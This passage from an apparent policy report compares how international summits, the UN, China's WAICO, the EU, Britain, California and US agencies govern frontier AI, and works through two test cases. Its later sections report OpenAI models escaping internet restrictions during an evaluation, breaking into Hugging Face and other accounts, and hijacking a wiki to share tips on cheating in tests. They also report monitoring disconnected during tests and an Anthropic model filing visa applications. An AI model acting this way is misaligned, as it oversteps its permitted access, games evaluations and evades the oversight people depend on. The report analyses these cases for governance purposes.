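| Paris, 2025 | Brief praise for earlier safety work | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | General call for secure and robust AI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

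One explanation for the change is that the summits grew. Most of the countries that joined later have no frontier developer and care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Governments showed the same priorities in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected in early 2026. They were the only group that put building capacity first, while most other groups chose safety, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

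But size can't be the whole explanation, because the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, did little better. Its leaders had lunch with AI executives at Évian in June 2026 and discussed how to share information about incidents. The meeting's best-developed commitments on AI concerned children's safety, and the leaders did not mention the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers in their texts. The change of government in Washington and the interests of the host countries probably mattered as much as the number of participants.

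### The subject returns

Extreme risk returned to the international agenda after the laboratory escapes of summer 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the appeal. A day later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, and they wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

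These demands go well beyond the Seoul text. Countries such as Iceland, Estonia and Latvia can make them more easily because they have no frontier developer to restrain. The Commission's support is more interesting, because the Commission already enforces compulsory testing in Europe and would gain if other markets required the same.

Finland then joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The developers who signed up in Seoul had already promised such tests, so the position on testing is roughly what it was in 2024, while the emphasis on sharing warnings reflects events since then.

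### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has two new bodies for AI, which all its members promised to create in a wider 2024 agreement on digital technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. They summarise the evidence on non-military AI but do not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. Neither body can make binding rules.

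The United States has become less willing to support the UN's work on AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China, and each government backed the other's text. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue, again without a vote. But when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and America's European allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN. The panel has two American members and two Chinese members.

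The panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report in July. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The two chairs declined to recommend any policy because they feared that this would politicise their findings. That is a sensible way to protect a scientific body, but it leaves policy decisions to the dialogue.

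The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

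There was no negotiated agreement. Instead, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, wrote a summary listing four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

- AI could greatly help development, if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
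- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although safe AI was one of the meeting's four themes and the panel had just presented its findings. The list probably reflects fairly well what 163 delegations could agree on. Several participants in an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the panel had at least widened the UN's attention from building capacity to include safety. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the Assembly would have to renew its mandate for it to continue after that.

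### AI companies at the Security Council

Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the Security Council can place legal duties on every country. It has 15 members, and the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto a decision.

The UN Security Council has discussed AI since 2023, and Washington at first encouraged these discussions. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a session in December 2024, where Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

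On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Clement Delangue and Bengio. Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

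According to Roytburg, Amodei proposed three steps. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check each other's compliance, and finally set up a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He added that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the common claim that competition leaves companies no choice.

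The first step would change little in law, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans making these weapons, with or without AI. But the convention has no inspectors, which makes Amodei's second step both more valuable and harder. Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his government would develop an AI system to help verify the convention. So the administration's rejection of a "globalist scheme" to control AI does not rule out all international checks.

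The Council also has a precedent for a narrow rule in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in 2004, with American and Chinese support. The resolution requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require countries to make developers test whether their models help such groups, an aim Washington and Beijing already share. But it would depend on two steps that look unlikely soon. The Trump administration would have to accept a UN requirement for mandatory testing, which it has refused to impose through its own voluntary system, and China would have to apply the requirement to open-weight models.

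### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July.

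SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 members, with 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The larger members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa. Together, the 37 countries have about two fifths of the world's population.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and every EU country stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list either, which suggests that closeness to the West is not the only reason for staying out. The three European members are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the EU, and would have to adopt the AI Act if they joined. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization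 and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 calls Serbia's decision to join WAICO a warning for Europe, because he thinks the organisation exists to make China's approach to governing AI seem normal.

International law professor Magliveras (2026) goes through WAICO's founding agreement article by article. Three of the organisation's four purposes concern making AI available to everyone, expanding cooperation and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The fourth is to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Members should also coordinate their rules and technical standards. The organisation covers only civilian AI.

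The six functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models, investigating incidents or inspecting developers. The agreement therefore offers even less on extreme risk than China's own AI Safety Governance Framework, which at least describes the dangers. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, observes that WAICO treats safety largely as a matter of spreading AI abilities to countries that lack them. A capable model might well make a country without cyber defenders safer, but spreading abilities does nothing to prevent misuse or loss of control, and it could make misuse easier.

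Members try to decide by consensus. If they fail, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of those present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. If all 37 countries joined but only the minimum of 25 attended and voted, 17 could pass a decision. China has no veto in the agreement as Magliveras describes it, although it hosts the headquarters and has by far the most AI to offer.

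The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by then and that China was the first to ratify. Magliveras warns that an organisation able to start with three members could end up as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

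Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. Ten of the 29 original signatories were African, so the speakers were wrong to say that few African countries were taking part. WAICO's appeal is practical, since China has promised its partners training and cooperation centres, and many of them already use cheap Chinese open-weight models.

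Blablová sees a chance for WAICO to improve safety by encouraging stricter tests, because leading Chinese models have been easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Its members would have good reason to ask for these tests. A hospital in Kenya that runs a Chinese model on its own computers, for example, has no developer watching for misuse, so it needs to know the model's weaknesses in advance. If WAICO collected test results and shared them with its members, it would do more for safety than most of the summit declarations.

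### Europe's channels to Beijing and Washington

European governments have talked to Beijing about AI for longer than the Trump administration has, but with modest results. The EU and China discussed AI at a high-level digital dialogue in September 2023, where the concrete outcome was a plan to improve the safety of products sold online. In May 2024, President Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI, in which France invited China to the Paris summit. China attended and signed the summit's statement, but the statement had little to do with extreme risk. Britain's invitation to the Bletchley summit achieved more, because China signed a declaration there that warned of catastrophic harm.

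The EU and the United States used to meet regularly in the Trade and Technology Council, where they agreed on definitions of AI terms. In April 2024 they also announced talks on testing methods between the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute. The council has not met under Trump. In a trade statement of August 2025, the EU instead said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. The group's declaration is not binding and is not about model safety. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so countries don't always have to choose between the American and Chinese groups.

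Britain has had the closer technical relationship with the United States. The two countries' testing institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and have since tested several models together, including China's Kimi K3. The political relationship has been less reliable. The two governments signed a technology partnership during Trump's state visit in September 2025, but Washington suspended it three months later over trade disputes. In September 2026 the White House also cut off the British institute's early access to American models for 17 days.

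Neither the EU nor Britain has a place in the talks between the United States and China. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced is between their two countries, and neither published text provides for warning any other country. If an American AI agent or a Chinese open-weight model disrupted a power grid in Spain, Spain could learn the cause after Washington and Beijing did.

The EU could offer the United States and China information about serious AI incidents. Companies that signed its Code of Practice must report these incidents to the AI Office, whereas no federal statute entitles Washington to such reports. The Office could propose an exchange in which each side passes on reports that affect the other. It would have to protect the companies' secrets, and companies might report less candidly if they knew that China could see the reports. An exchange with the United States alone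 would be easier to arrange.

### Britain's plan for the G20

In September, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told the General Assembly that he would seek common principles and standards to provide transparency and access, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports. Britain will chair the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU, in 2027.

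The plan is now named the Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Foreign Office has promised details after the Miami summit in December, in an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

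Britain has some advantages as a broker. It brought China and the United States together at Bletchley, and its institute understands frontier models better than almost any other government body. But it is a close American ally and depends on Washington's goodwill for access to those models, so Beijing may not see it as neutral. It also has no law requiring the checks it wants others to accept.

The larger obstacle is that the G20 works by consensus, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. A Politico story relayed by the Greek site Enikos describes an alternative, a "coalition of the willing". The G20 has recently gone ahead without the United States, which boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The members who attended adopted a declaration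 anyway, although Argentina declined to endorse it.

A compact without the United States would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based. It could still have some effect if the EU took part, because American companies want to sell there and the AI Office can already order them to act. Including the United States would probably require a much weaker compact. Incident reporting is the part most likely to remain, since Bessent has proposed it to China, Altman and Amodei have asked for it at the UN, and it doesn't require any government to let foreign experts test its companies' models.

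## The rules side by side: documents, one model and one incident

Governments can sign the same declaration and still treat the same AI model very differently. Researchers have looked for agreement by comparing official texts line by line. A more demanding comparison is to apply each set of rules to one model, or to look at how officials responded in 2026 to a real model and break-in.

### What the texts have in common

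*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. It left out international declarations because the researchers wanted to know what each country says to its own people.

They read every document in its original language and pulled out 430 passages about risks or ways of governing AI. They sorted the passages into categories adapted from the AGORA database and rated the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

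| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
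| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps between Chinese and American documents mostly concern ordinary product quality. Extreme risk falls under "dangerous capabilities", where the documents overlap most on chemical and biological weapons. The Chinese documents contain little about mass persuasion, and much less than the American ones about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

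Even on weapons, China and the United States had different tests in mind. A benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese government institute, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content, which an official tests for by checking whether the model refuses a question. Under Biden's 2023 order, the question was how much an AI model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. To answer that, researchers have to find out whether a novice gets further with the model than without it.

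The ratings depend on judgement. Two of the researchers rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they agreed. The American sample is also lopsided, with 161 of its 189 passages coming from the executive branch. Many of those are from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The Chinese documents include two draft laws by scholars that the legislature has never adopted.

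Some of the agreement soon disappeared. A Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that policy changes fast and that the topics two countries agree on may not be the most valuable to discuss. Their study is useful for seeing what diplomats could have talked about in 2024, but it does not reliably describe the rules of late 2026.

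CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the promises that companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that they converge on how to govern a model. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce its model's risks. They diverge on which models and which harms to cover.

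The agreement is real, but only three of the six state bills have become law, and of those only California's SB 53 is already in force. The comparison also leaves out China and penalties.

CSIS thinks the texts are alike mainly because the same companies, academics and campaigners helped to shape them, rather than because one government copied another. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, helped to lead a drafting group for the EU's Code and co-wrote the report that informed SB 53. The American bills also became more alike by losing their strictest parts. Legislators removed a ban on releasing high-risk models from an early version of New York's law, for example. The requirements the texts share are therefore close to what the leading companies were already doing.

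The word "transparency" can also cover very different rules. The University of Turku overview finds that all three jurisdictions rely on transparency, and counts both American disclosure laws and China's algorithm filing as examples. In California, the developer publishes its safety framework, so journalists and rival companies can look for weaknesses in it. Developers in China submit their documents to a regulator, and outsiders never see most of what they file.

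Similar wording still lets a company use much of the same safety framework in California and the EU, and it lets negotiators focus on the terms they disagree about. But to find out whether officials would treat the same model alike, we have to apply the rules to it.

### One powerful model in three markets

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the EU's threshold and three times California's. At two dollars per chip-hour, the training would cost about $420 million. In its own tests, the company finds that the model can break into well-defended networks without help. It plans to offer the model as a public chatbot in California, the EU and China in December 2026, without publishing the weights. It has $10 billion in annual revenue and has signed the EU's Code.

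The Chinese part is somewhat artificial because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. The table also includes the US federal government, whose rules would apply alongside California's.

| | What the company must do before release | Whom it must tell, and when | Who may stop it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release | The Office of Emergency Services, about every three months, on risks from using the model internally | Nobody under SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
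| US federal government | Nothing; it may ask the NSA to assess the model and give agencies up to 30 days with it before other partners | Nobody before release, unless it takes part | Nobody under the June order, though officials can use export controls to cut off foreign users | None under the June order |
| EU | Test for hacking and other systemic risks, normally with outside evaluators; add safeguards until the risk is acceptable; protect the weights | The Commission, within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP; the AI Office, with a report on the model before release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it, but does not have to approve it first | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, here $300 million |
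| China | Pass a security assessment, mostly of the model's content, and get a filing number | The provincial internet regulator, usually months before launch | The regulator can withhold the number or suspend the service | Fines under other laws |

China can stop the launch but does not test for the danger the company has found. The NSA does test for it, but has no power to block a release. California requires the company to keep the promises in its own framework. The attorney general can sue if the company said it would restrict a model that can break into networks and then doesn't, but if the framework is vague, there may be no grounds to sue.

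The EU is the only one of the four with both a duty to test for hacking and the power to act on the result. Its weakness is timing. With 100,000 of the H100 chips common in 2023 and 2024, the company would cross the EU's threshold on the third day of training and finish after about three months. It would have to notify the Commission by around day 17, and the AI Office would have the company's safety framework by about day 52, five weeks before training ended. But the company would probably not know yet how well the model could hack. The Office would learn that only from the report on the model, which may still be an interim version at launch.

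Chinese reviewers have a lot of discretion, so an official who noticed the model's hacking skills could probably delay the filing anyway. But an official using a test account to ask a list of political questions is unlikely to notice them.

The penalties also differ widely. California would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum fine. For a company that wants to sell in China, losing that market could matter more than any fine.

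Suppose that a few weeks after release, criminals use the model to permanently damage a power grid. In the EU, the company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. In China, the grid's operator must report within an hour, but the model's developer may not have to report anything. In California, the company has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, it may not have to report at all if the criminals directed the attack themselves.

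### The same company with a smaller model

Training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $70 million. That is still five times the EU's compute threshold, so the company's duties there would not change. Neither China's filing system nor the NSA's test depends on computing power. In California, however, the model would be at half the threshold, so none of SB 53's duties would apply to it, even if it could hack as well as the larger model.

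The model could still become a frontier model under California's SB 53, because the law also counts compute used in further training. Fine-tuning it with more than another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take it over the threshold.

Many models may fall into this gap. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above California's 10²⁶ threshold is probably higher, because several leading companies no longer disclose how much computing power they use. Even so, the threshold affects who is covered more than the wording of the duties does, although studies of the texts mostly compare the wording.

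### How governments responded to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model much like the one in the example. Anthropic did not release it to the public, so most of the release rules were irrelevant.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an Anthropic representative later told members of the European Parliament that the participants had found more than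 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month.

CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold the model, and that another company might have released it for commercial reasons. This was a fair assessment in April, because SB 53 gives nobody that power and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules.

#### The United States

Anthropic was already talking to American officials about what the model could do. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would put such models through a process before release. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The order that followed on 2 June made participation voluntary.

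Ten days later the government used compulsion after all. CSIS reports that an export-control directive of 12 June barred non-US citizens from using either Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. The United States was able to do this even though it has no licensing system for AI models. But the power is blunt because it works by nationality. It doesn't protect anyone from Americans who misuse a model, and it also shuts out foreign defenders.

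#### The European Union

The Commission first tried persuasion. On 17 April its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that by signing the Code, Anthropic had accepted a duty to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. This is a broad reading, because the Act itself covers models on the European market.

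Anthropic then declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, IAPP reported. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to make ENISA the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

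The American directive came 11 days after that. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission confirmed the offer had still not led to access. In September, about five months after the first announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version. It is hard to say whether the Commission's new powers led to this access, because they took effect only weeks after Washington had started to lift its restrictions. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that neither side has said which configuration ENISA received. This matters because a version with its safeguards on may show much less of what the model can do.

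CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concluded that the EU was waiting for access to AI rather than shaping its development, and that Washington could block that access overnight. It wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. The EU would then depend less on what developers say about their models, but it would still need access to them, and a legal right to examine a model is of limited use if the developer's own government forbids the company to hand it over.

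#### Britain and China

Britain responded to Mythos without any new legal power and continued to rely on AISI's agreements with developers. In September, those agreements did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1. So although Britain has one of the world's best testing teams, its claim to the model was no stronger than ENISA's, and for a time it was weaker.

China's filing system did not cover the model, because nobody was offering it to the Chinese public. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to a contributor to ChinaFile, who describes Beijing's official reaction as muted. Chinese security companies were more open and acknowledged that China had no comparable tool. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security firm 360, said the winners would be those who used AI agents to build new systems for both attack and defence.

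This response is a reason to doubt that a frightening model will bring governments together. Mythos helped start the talks between Washington and Beijing, but it also gave China a reason to build its own version as fast as possible. Both reactions make sense for a government that fears an attack.

### The break-ins by OpenAI's agents

That summer's other test of the rules did not involve a decision about whether to release a model. In July, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems and suspected an AI agent. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had broken in during an internal evaluation, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Newsday. On 28 July OpenAI said the models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to the company.

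According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, agents had first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May, and the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time.

#### Who had to be told?

OpenAI informed government authorities and the police, according to ORX, an association that collects information on operational risk. It is less clear whether any law required this.

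Nobody was hurt, so the break-in does not count as a loss of control under SB 53. California could still try to apply the law's provision on models that deceive their developers. That provision exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing for hacking. California would also have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The state keeps incident reports secret, and no lawsuit under SB 53 over the break-ins had become public by early December.

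The EU's stricter Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns that its model was involved. If the alert of 5 July was enough for OpenAI to know this, the deadline was 10 July. OpenAI could argue that an alert about suspicious activity is not yet knowledge of a break-in. The Commission may have to settle this kind of dispute through its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

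After its agents took over a wiki to share tips on cheating in tests, OpenAI argued in September that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). It has a point, because neither law makes clear whether the hijacking of an obscure website must be reported. But OpenAI had signed a Code with deadlines and definitions, so it could have treated a doubtful case as reportable.

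#### The federal reporting mandate

The US government made incident reporting compulsory, at least in name, only after Anthropic had incidents of its own. On 8 October the company told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public online form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day Trump's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report and fix such incidents, calling this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

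The trigger is an odd choice, because twenty applications that nobody processed did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials may have acted because the applications involved the government's own website, or because they were the latest in a series of incidents. Companies now have a broad federal instruction with no legal penalty and a narrow Californian law with a small penalty.

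#### Congress

Democrats in Congress have mostly written letters. Casar first wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and later complained that it had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI could leave these questions unanswered because members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own. In January, Democrats take control of both chambers, and their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony.

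#### Europe, Britain and China

Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that the attack involved an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's latest version. This may help the European Commission get around the AI Act's exemption for testing. The exemption would be a weak defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, but a stronger one for the unreleased model, which OpenAI described as even more capable.

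Britain is not known to have announced an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents. The government's most concrete step has been to consider covering AI incidents in its planned cybersecurity bill.

No Chinese regulator is known to have changed the filing tests because of the break-ins. If the same thing had happened inside a Chinese laboratory, the developer could probably have kept it secret, because the victim would have been the one required to report the attack.

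### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The most forceful American response so far has come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no AI safety law to enforce. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry began that summer.

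On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the same day the company was presenting to investors before its stock market listing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

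These FTC demands are compulsory, unlike almost everything else in federal AI policy, and a company that refuses can end up in court. The FTC can therefore compel companies to hand over information that CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force can only request, including what executives knew and when.

Turning that knowledge into a case will be harder. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. To prove deception, it would have to show that a company misled people in a way that mattered to them, for example by advertising controls it knew did not work. That is probably why it asked for marketing materials. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that a practice causes substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Hugging Face was the obvious victim in July, but it is a company, and the agency is usually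 concerned with the public that buys or uses a product. The FTC could argue that Hugging Face's own users were put at risk.

A separate lawsuit fits consumer law better. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case is about everyday harms, so a court could rule for the states without considering whether OpenAI can keep its models under control.

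The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. But it can obtain an order governing the company's conduct for years, and seek large fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order against an AI company could require it to isolate its tests from the internet, keep its monitoring on and pay for regular outside audits. Congress has not imposed those duties on any developer, so the first binding federal rules on containing AI models could come from a settlement. They would bind only the company that settled, and a commission with other priorities could enforce them less strictly.
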